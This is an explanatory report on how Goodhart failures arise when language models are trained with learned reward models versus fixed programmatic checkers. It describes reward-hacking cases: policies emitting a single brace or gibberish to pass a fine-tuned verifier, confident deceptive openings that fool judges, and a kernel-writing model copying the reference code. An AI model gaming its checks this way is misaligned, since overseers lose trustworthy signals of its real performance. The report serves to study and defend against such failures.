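# Which Goodhart failures a fixed programmatic checker removes and which it leaves

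## What a proxy reward is and how optimising one can fail

A proxy reward is the score that a training process maximises in place of what its designers want. Designers of language models need one because no program can take an essay or a piece of software and compute how well it meets their intent, especially if they never wrote that intent down. So they choose something computable that usually matches their intent, such as the rating a human reader would give or whether a program passes its tests, and train the model to raise that. Economists call the danger in this Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The name now covers almost any case in which pressure on a measure makes it unreliable.

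In the early 2020s, the usual proxy for language models was a second neural network trained to predict human ratings. Developers have since moved much of their training, especially in mathematics and programming, to rewards computed by a fixed program. Many expected this change to prevent the old failure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that a deterministic program leaves no flawed reward model to hack and the "only failure mode" is a response that passes without being correct. That exception could be small or could be most of the problem, depending on how many ways a response can pass without being correct and which of them a program rules out.

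### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement learning treats the model under training as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The training software draws a prompt from a dataset, samples several responses from the policy and obtains a reward for each. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is much simpler than the classical setting of a robot or a game. In the standard case, a response does not affect the next prompt, and a single reward covers the whole response, however much reasoning precedes the answer.

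DeepSeek's best-known run shows the arithmetic. For the model R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents, the team sampled 16 responses to each question and compared each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses pass and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing response gets an "advantage" $A_i$ of roughly +1.73 and each failing one roughly −0.58. The update makes the passing responses more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The four passing responses get the same advantage even if one of them reached the right number by a lucky guess, because the formula uses only the rewards. The method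 still works well: R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run.

### Learned reward models and fixed checkers

A learned reward model is a neural network trained on human or model judgements to predict how good a response is. Usually, a judge compares two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred one the higher score. For the helpfulness reward in R1, DeepSeek used its earlier model V3 as the judge. V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict. The trained network is useful because it can score responses that nobody has judged, but its scores for unfamiliar responses can be wrong in ways that depend on accidents of the training data. Reward-model exploitation happens when optimisation finds responses that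 the model overrates because of these errors. It grows with optimisation regularly enough that researchers have fitted scaling laws to it.

A fixed checker is a program that returns the reward by rule and that nobody trains or changes during the run. A frozen language model acting as judge does not qualify, because its verdicts come from trained weights rather than a rule.

DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards when training R1 on mathematics, code and logic, citing the reward hacking it had seen with neural reward models in large-scale training. It could not write rules for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it kept learned reward models for those. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking. A fixed checker is thus an option only where someone can state a rule, and designers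 write rules for what is easy to specify.

The simplest checkers match answers. In *Tülu 3*, the report on an openly documented family of models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took the last number in a response to a school mathematics problem and compared it with the stored solution. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a program that compares strings may reject either "1/2" or "0.5", although they are the same number. Unit tests run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Format and constraint rules inspect the response itself. R1's format reward, for instance, required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, and the Tülu team wrote a separate verification function for each constraint template.

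Other checkers need no stored answer. In *RLVE* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training problems, the Sudoku checker tests whether the grid obeys the rules of Sudoku, since a puzzle may have many solutions. Simulators and game engines produce outcomes that a program can read. A game ends in a win or a loss, and *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes how to turn simulated physical systems into questions with checkable answers. Proof checkers are the strictest type. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in the proof language Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the complete proof term underlying whatever the user wrote. The reward is then typically a yes or no on the finished proof, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided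 Tree Search* (2026).

Unit tests and constraint rules are what *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls one-sided, because a failure is reliable evidence that the response is wrong, while a pass shows only that it met a necessary condition. A pass from Lean's kernel shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but as Gupta and Joshi observe, that statement may not express the intended problem.

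### The RLVR objective

The Tülu team gave the approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and wrote its objective as the reward from the checker minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big), \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

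Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from which training started. Lambert and colleagues set α to 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further. The formula is the one developers already used for human feedback, except that $v$ replaces the learned reward model. The policy receives α whenever its response passes the program's test, so "if correct" in the formula means only that the response passed.

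The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the trained policy has moved from its starting model. To compute it, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, and average this over responses drawn from the trained policy. A policy that has not changed scores zero. One that always gives a single response, to which the starting model assigned a probability of one in a thousand, scores ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. A high β keeps the policy near responses the starting model would have produced, where the proxy has presumably been tested, while a low β lets it move far from them if that raises the reward.

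In the Tülu experiments, lowering β moved the policy further from its starting model, and its average score across the whole set of benchmarks usually fell. The designers wanted a good general-purpose model, but the checkers covered only mathematics and instruction-following, so the reward did not measure the other abilities such a model needs. The lower average is therefore not evidence that the policy fooled a checker.

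Many developers of reasoning models have nevertheless dropped the penalty. Lambert gives two reasons: training runs had become much longer, and the reward seemed less prone to over-optimisation. DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1-Zero, but set its coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so it penalised only drift since the last replacement. Developers have therefore weakened or removed this safeguard partly because they trust the checker, although the safeguard would matter most if that trust were misplaced.

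Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide the vocabulary for what can go wrong under this objective. They write $R(x,y)=1$ if the checker accepts a response and $c(x,y)=1$ if the response is in fact correct. An accepted error is a response with $R=1$ and $c=0$: it passes the checker but fails the intended task (a false positive, in statistical language). If the checker never rejects a correct response, which they assume for simplicity, the expected reward is

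$$J_R = p_G + p_H,$$

where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ that of an accepted error. The reward depends on the sum alone. A policy that shifts ten percentage points from $p_G$ to $p_H$ looks exactly as good to the training process as before.

In this report, reward hacking means that the proxy reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or fails to rise. Moya and colleagues use a narrower definition, which goes back to Joar Skalse and co-authors and requires true performance to fall. A developer who watches only the reward curve would find either a fall or a plateau in true performance hard to spot.

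### Four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart

The term "reward hacking" describes an outcome. The standard source for the mechanisms behind it is AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant's 2017 list of four. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave a simple model of each, in which a regulator has a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$. In the basic case, the regulator accepts whatever scores above some threshold.

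**Regressional Goodhart.** Selecting on a proxy also selects for the proxy's error. In the model $M = G + \text{noise}$, a case with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and favourable noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case two points above average in $M$ has an expected $G$ one point above average, and noise accounts for the other point. Height correlates with basketball skill, but the tallest person in town is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also mild, since $G$ still rises on average as $M$ does.

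**Extremal Goodhart.** Optimisation reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary cases. One version, which they call model insufficiency, arises when somebody has fitted a simple relationship to ordinary data and the terms left out become large further along. In the other, a change of regime, the relationship itself switches at some point:

$$G = M + x \;\text{ for } M \le a, \qquad G = M + y \;\text{ for } M > a.$$

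Their example of extremal Goodhart is an instrument for measuring wind speed that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Below that limit, the readings predict storm damage well, but above it they do not. Unlike regressional Goodhart, extremal Goodhart can make the goal worse in absolute terms as the proxy improves.

In **causal Goodhart**, an action raises the proxy without affecting the goal. In the simplest model, the regulator sets the metric $M$ directly, and whatever connected it with the goal $G$ no longer matters. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the average mark without improving what pupils know. In subtler forms, someone intervenes on a link between the goal and the metric, or on a common cause of both. Coaching pupils in how to sit tests, for example, raises their scores on two related tests and makes each score less useful for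 predicting the other. One can recognise causal Goodhart because it disappears when one only selects cases that already have high scores and does nothing to produce those scores.

In **adversarial Goodhart**, an agent with its own goal knowingly exploits the proxy. The usual illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. In the formal model, the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $X$ is noise. The agent knows this and selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A$ is the agent's goal. If $X$ averages zero and is independent of $G_A$, then $M_A$ and $G_A$ are uncorrelated across all cases. But the regulator admits only cases with a high $M_R$, in which $X$ tends to be positive, and this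 selection makes $M_A$ and $G_A$ positively correlated among the admitted cases.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to Garrabrant, argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, so the correlation has not collapsed. The response proposes reserving the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. This seems right as a point about the law's original wording, but the category is still worth keeping for training on a checker. A coach who picks players by height selects once, whereas reinforcement learning selects, updates the policy on what it selected and samples again from the result, thousands of times. An error that is harmless in a single selection may not stay harmless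 when selection is repeated.

### Where the proxy and the intent differ

The four kinds describe how a failure happens, but not at which step from wish to running code the reward diverged from the intent. AI safety researchers have a separate scheme for this, a sequence of five specifications, and have tried to assign a Goodhart kind to each gap between consecutive specifications. The example in the table is a model learning to write a function that sorts lists.

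| Specification | What it is | In the example | Gap to the next rung, and its Goodhart kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | What the designers wish for | Code that sorts any list and that colleagues can maintain | Regressional |
| Model | The best proxy that the chosen formalism can express | The best possible suite of input–output tests | Extremal |
| Design | The objective the designers settled on | Twenty particular tests | Causal |
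| Implementation | The code that runs, with its surroundings | The test script and the machine it runs on | None; a failure of robustness |
| Revealed | The objective one would infer from behaviour | What the trained model's functions do | – |

Regressional failure arises because no suite of input–output tests can express maintainability. Even the best suite therefore differs somewhat from the wish, and selecting on it also selects for the difference. Extremal failure arises because the twenty tests an engineer writes down approximate that best suite on ordinary submissions but may have their maximum somewhere else. In a well-known boat-racing game, the reward for hitting targets along the course went with good racing until a trained agent scored more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly. The scheme places tampering, where a program overwrites its own score or the file that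 holds it, between design and implementation. This is a causal failure because the goal is only one influence on the score, and overwriting the score leaves the goal untouched. The last gap covers policies that fail to learn what the code actually rewards.

The researchers who proposed this correspondence were unsure about two parts of it. First, a badly chosen formalism can be wrong in systematic ways, so the top gap may produce extremal failures as well as regressional ones. Second, adversarial Goodhart has no rung on the ladder. One of the researchers originally put it near the lower end but later dropped that idea, because an agent with its own goal can exploit any difference between intent and running code, wherever on the ladder it occurs.

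Two stretches of the ladder matter for a fixed checker. The specification gap, from the top down to the design, is the difference between what the designers want and what the checker is designed to test. The implementation gap is the difference between what the checker is designed to test and what its running code accepts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places the weakness of RLVR in the specification gap. Programmatic rewards are narrow because they reward the final answer and ignore the steps that led to it, though people often assume they are robust. Ordinary bugs cause the implementation gap. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), realistic bugs made checkers for mathematics,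 code and structured tool calls accept whole regions of wrong outputs, which simple search and small-scale reinforcement learning exploited to get high reward with low correctness.

These bugs fit the one-to-one assignment poorly. They fall in the implementation gap, which the ladder reserves for causal Goodhart, but they involve no tampering. When the policy produces a wrong answer that happens to pass, the update reinforces it, which is ordinary selection for the proxy's error.

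The mechanism of a failure is better kept separate from the gap in which it occurs. "Specification Goodhart", a term sometimes listed beside the other four, names a place where proxy and intent differ, not a fifth mechanism. If the designers wanted sound reasoning but built a checker for answers, a response that guesses the right number after faulty reasoning is a regressional failure in the specification gap. A wrong answer that passes because of the off-by-one bug is also regressional, but in the implementation gap. A response that rewrites the test script is a causal failure in that same gap. The distinction matters in practice because debugging can fix a faulty script, but it cannot make a checker that only matches answers evaluate the reasoning.

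### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The comments on Garrabrant's taxonomy also include the complaint that "adversarial" is far broader than the other three categories, and the suggestion to split it, for instance by separating badly shaped incentives from corrupted information. David Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had conceded this in their joint paper. In later work he came to think that all multi-agent failures are at root single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, the adversarial category identifies who is exploiting the proxy, and one of the other three is still needed to explain how.

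Machine learning also has its own, older use of the word "adversarial", which adds to the confusion when discussing language models. An adversarial input is one that a search has adjusted until a learned model misjudges it. Gupta and Joshi mention language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. An outside attacker may run the search, or the search may be reinforcement learning itself, which will reinforce the colon once the policy has produced it often enough. The policy doesn't need a goal of its own or any understanding of what a judge is in either case. This failure is a form of reward-model exploitation, and its mechanism is regressional or extremal.

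Adversarial Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, requires an agent with a goal. They distinguish an agent whose goal existed before the regulator chose a metric from one whose goal the regulator changed by offering an incentive. They write the second agent's goal as $G_A' = G_A + M_R$, the old goal plus the regulator's metric, as with the cobra breeders. Reinforcement learning looks much like this second case, because the reward changes the policy. But training can make a policy more likely to produce outputs that pass the checker without giving it the goal of passing, and the errors the checker accepts may be identical to those from a policy that has that goal. Telling the two apart requires evidence about what the policy is pursuing. One source is its behaviour when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user wants, which researchers have begun to use to test for reward-seeking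 models.

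## Exploiting the mistakes of a learned reward model

Most of the case for fixed checkers comes from experience with the learned reward models they replaced. A learned reward model can score nearly every response in its test set correctly and still badly misdirect training, because of how developers fit it and how the policy then uses it.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

The paired comparisons behind most reward models suit human judges, who find it hard to mark responses consistently out of ten but can usually say which of two they prefer. The standard statistical model for such data, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$. The chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on its lead over the other:

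$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. To find the scores, developers take a pretrained language model, add an output that produces a single number, and adjust the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

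where $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push fades once the winner has a comfortable lead.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and no particular score means "correct". The loss also has terms only for pairs in the dataset, so any other response gets whatever score the fitted network happens to compute.

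A learned reward model picks up the biases of the judges whose preferences it is trained on. If they favour long answers, it will score long answers higher. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an attempt to keep this bias out of the helpfulness reward model by making the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe on its own instead of being compared with another.

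### How the policy finds the errors

Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training data. A reward model can fit such data by rewarding length, and it will also do well on held-out pairs from the same source. It fails only on answers much longer than any in the data, where extra words no longer add quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They had seen the problem in practice, when policies they had optimised wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

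A reward model might seldom overrate a response in ordinary use, but optimisation selects for high scores and so favours overrated responses. Suppose a reward model gives one response in a thousand a higher score than any good response can earn. The fault would barely show up in a held-out test. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns an overrated response 0.1% of the time when $n=1$ and 63% of the time when $n=1000$, since $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$.

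Reinforcement learning produces the same result gradually, because each update makes overrated responses more common in the next batch. The reward model stays fixed, fitted to responses from an earlier policy. For this reason, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe optimisation against a learned reward as a distributional shift, where a reward that is accurate on its training distribution may still fail to produce good behaviour.

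### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far one can optimise against a learned reward before results get worse. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

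In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They measured distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, set the starting policy's gold score to zero, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

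The coefficient α measures the initial benefit of optimisation, and β measures how quickly that benefit runs out. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The curve returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Searching that far gains nothing over the untrained policy, although the proxy score has kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the curve returns to zero at $e\approx 2.7$ times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope approaches infinity.

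The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1000$, and it still predicted the gold scores when they then ran $n=60{,}000$. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is exactly $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so the new run extended the range from about 6 nats to about 10.

Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold scores, and β for both methods fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

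In this setting, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also warn against using KL distance to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement.

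### Goodhart kinds in the fitted curves

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds. If the proxy $\hat X$ equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Regressional Goodhart alone would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but never make it fall. Proxy scores grew roughly linearly with $d$, so the team interpreted the difference between their slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

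The gold scores did fall, so either the noise violated these assumptions, for instance by having heavy tails, or another mechanism was at work. Gao and colleagues expected most of the decline, and so most of β, to come from extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves out of the proxy's training distribution and the relation between proxy and gold weakens. If so, β falls with proxy size because larger proxies are more robust outside their training data. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may reward length itself, so that longer answers score higher without being better. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because the models were too weak for it, and they cautioned that the curves may no longer hold once models are strong enough.

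This assignment is an interpretation of two fitted coefficients, not a measurement of four mechanisms. The gold standard is also a learned model of the same family as the proxies, and may share some of their errors. The main limitation the team names is that the setting leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what humans want. The curves therefore capture only reward-model exploitation. The omitted mismatch is a version of the specification gap, and it can remain when a program replaces the network.

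### DeepSeek's case for rules

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes rule-based validation as resistant to manipulation but gives no measurement of this. The description covers mathematics problems whose answer goes in a marked box and programming problems with test cases. Where the correct answer was free-form text, DeepSeek used a learned model to decide whether a response matched it, and for creative writing the model scored the response without a reference. To make that model harder to exploit, DeepSeek included in its training data the chain of reasoning that led to each preference.

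R1-Zero is stronger evidence because the run was so long. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone, with 512 responses per step, so the rules scored about 5.3 million responses. R1's preference-based rewards ran for only 400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME competition rose steeply over the run, with no collapse like the one Gao and colleagues saw. But AIME scoring counts only final answers, so it would not expose unsound reasoning. The model also developed habits the rules did not penalise, such as mixing languages.

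Besides reward hacking, DeepSeek gives a practical reason for avoiding learned reward models. A reward model needs retraining once the policy begins to exploit it, which takes computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek raises the same objection to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of its final answer. It also writes that a model-based version "inevitably leads to reward hacking", citing Gao and colleagues. Their curves support a weaker claim, that optimising against a frozen reward model helps up to a peak but eventually does harm.

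A supplement to the R1 paper describes reward hacking that DeepSeek saw in a run with the helpfulness reward model. The reward trended upwards while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to the policy learning to exploit systematic biases in the reward model at the expense of human preferences. The chart fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The helpfulness model was trained only on questions that needed no extended reasoning, so contest programming may have declined because the reward did nothing to maintain it. A direct test would have compared the reward with new human judgements of helpfulness.

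The finished R1 does not show the same trade-off. During its last stage of reinforcement learning, which combined rule-based rewards with a brief period of preference reward, its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. But a language model judges the AlpacaEval answers, so part of that gain could reflect a bias that the judge and the reward model share.

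DeepSeek's results also cannot separate the danger of a learned reward from the difficulty of the tasks it scored, because DeepSeek used rules on tasks with definite answers and learned models on tasks without them.

### Rules and models on the same task

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares programs and language models on the same task, deciding whether a mathematical answer matches a stored solution. This is easier than predicting human preference because the model can see the right answer. If learned judges fail even here, their failures are due more to the judges themselves than to vagueness in the task.

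They first measured accuracy on a fixed set of responses. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, generated two responses to each problem, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses. Human annotators agreed closely with its labels on a sample. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three widely used rule-based verifiers all had precision above 99%, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged only 86%.

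Language models recognized many of the correct answers that the rules had missed. The team therefore built hybrid verifiers, in which a model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers. On the cases that the rules rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

Reinforcement learning reversed that order. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each verifier. At every checkpoint, they compared the policy's reward with GPT-4o's verdicts on its responses to 1,000 training problems.

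| Source of the reward | Average on six mathematics benchmarks, best checkpoint | Reward compared with GPT-4o's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 41.0 | – |
| Rules only | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then the small model before fine-tuning | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then the small model after fine-tuning | 55.6 | Far above them after about 450 iterations |

With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward surged after about 450 iterations, while correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, both of which the verifier accepted. The table understates the damage because it shows only the best checkpoint of each run, and this run ended in collapse. The hybrid design made the exploit easy to reach because the rules correctly rejected the brace but then passed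 it on to the fine-tuned verifier.

The team then tried 13 types of deceptive answer on a range of model verifiers. Answers that opened with, for example, a confident statement that they were correct fooled the small model 21.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 35.0% after. Larger size helped some models more than others. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted at most 1.3% of the deceptive answers in each main category, but a mathematics specialist of the same size accepted 37.8% of those that came with an explanation.

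By contrast, learned verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning resisted nearly all the deceptive answers. When the team trained a policy with one of these, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, so a learned reward can survive a training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker something to manipulate, and that training only on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a model to ignore surface features.

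Before fine-tuning, the small model accepted 23.6% of empty or meaningless symbols in the direct tests, yet no hacking appeared when it supplied the second opinion in training. The team guesses that the policy was too weak to find the fault, so a run without hacking may not show that the model is reliable. A stronger policy might also find faults in the rules, whose good record here comes from policies of one modest size.

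These results also qualify the R1 paper's claim that language models that compare an answer with a reference solution are, like rules, robust protection against reward hacking. DeepSeek's judge was the far larger V3, which may explain part of the disagreement. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in large judges too, including GPT-4o. That raises a slight doubt about using GPT-4o as the standard in Huang and colleagues' experiment, although it did not accept the braces and gibberish there.

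### Correct answers that rules reject

The rules, by contrast, mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. They could reject "180 minutes" where the stored solution was "3 hours", or 90° where it was 0.5π. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four mathematics datasets. On general science questions, the rule-based verifier used in training recognised only 47% of correct answers. Recall also fell as the models producing the answers became stronger, apparently because the problems that only stronger models could solve tend to have answers that can be written in many ways.

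A false rejection is less dangerous than a false acceptance because it offers no reward for a policy to pursue, but it can still limit performance. In the mathematics runs, training with the hybrid verifier that used the unmodified small model scored 2.3 points higher than training with the rules alone, and longer training did not close the gap. On the science questions, the difference was 3.6 points. Adding the model's check increased training time by about a quarter.

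False rejections also change the balance between honest and dishonest success. Moya and colleagues' formula for the expected reward, $J_R=p_G+p_H$, assumes that there are none. If the checker accepts only a fraction $\rho$ of correct responses, it becomes

$$J_R=\rho\,p_G+p_H.$$

With $\rho=0.47$, a correct response receives less than half the average reward of an accepted error. The policy can harmlessly raise $\rho$ by learning to write its answers in the form the rule expects. But on a problem where the rule rejects every correct response the policy produces, only accepted errors receive any reward. Training can reinforce such an error very strongly when it is rare, because the formula DeepSeek used gives a response an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one in a group of 16 to pass, compared with +1.73 if four pass.

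### Repairing learned rewards

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that these failures are a reason to improve reward models, not to abandon them. Some evidence supports this, since Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies held up better. They also calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh data $k$ times during a run would raise the final gold score by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\ln k$, assuming the coefficients stay the same each time. Retraining counters the extremal part of the problem but does not change the regressional part, which they associate with α.

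*AutoRule* (2025) instead makes the reward more explicit. It has a language model reason about why people preferred one response to another, extracts general rules from that reasoning, and rewards the policy for following them. Over two passes through the training data, one of the three baseline methods avoided reward hacking on prompts like those in training, while the extracted rules helped on unfamiliar prompts as well. A language model still decides whether a response follows each rule, so these are not fixed checkers like R1-Zero's. AlpacaEval, one of the two measures of success, also depends on a language-model judge.

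Such repairs seem to delay the harm from optimisation, and for many purposes that is enough. A developer who needs 400 training steps can use a reward model that would fail at 4,000. A fixed checker is attractive when developers want to train for much longer than they can trust any learned score.

### What disappears with the learned model

Replacing the network with a program removes generalisation error in the statistical sense, because a checker has no training data that a response could be far from. The checker applies its rule even to a strange response. If the verdict is wrong, the rule does not fit the case, and an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it, which nobody can do for a score computed from billions of fitted parameters.

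A fixed checker also removes the bias inherited from raters. An answer matcher gives no credit for length, confidence or flattery, because it isn't trained on raters' preferences. But people still write the stored solutions and the tests, and a mistake in either becomes an error in the reward.

A fixed checker also removes the reward for persuading a judge. The deceptive openings that fooled the fine-tuned verifier work by influencing how a model reads the rest of the response. A program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one does not interpret the surrounding text, so no argument in that text can raise the score. DeepSeek's claim about resistance to manipulation is right in this sense.

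The program's verdicts can still be wrong, although *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, treats code that passes its unit tests as functionally correct.

*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors by having them replace a reference implementation with a faster one of their own. Some responses passed without doing this. A small model often called or copied the reference, which passed because its output was correct. The team moved to a stronger model, which on harder tasks rewrote only the trivial operations and left the computationally demanding ones unchanged. The team then added a rule that gave zero reward to any response using the reference library's functions. The judge in both cases was a fixed program rather than a learned model, and it checked less than its designers wanted.

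A checker can also test the wrong property. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts and rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

Training on rule-based rewards also does not reliably produce a policy that avoids exploiting other graders' weaknesses. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tasks with tools and exploitable shortcuts, recorded exploits in 0.6% of runs for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model using only rule-based rewards. All of their training after the base model differs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. But it is evidence against the idea that a model trained only on rule-based rewards has no occasion to learn exploitation.

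The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured does not require a learned reward either. Karwowski and colleagues produced it in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, where the proxy was a fixed table of numbers and there were no raters. They built each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one, then optimised it increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first improved and then declined. That figure depends on the environments they chose and gives little indication of how often a language model's checker would fail.

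## Selecting for wrong answers that pass

The proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' environments were numbers that a policy could usually push slightly higher. Most fixed checkers return only a pass or a fail, which limits regressional Goodhart but does not remove it.

### From a score to a pass

In Manheim and Garrabrant's noise model, if the goal and the noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 has a true value of 1 on average, and one that scores 4 has a true value of 2. Searching harder finds responses with higher scores and, on average, higher true values, but the gap between the two also grows.

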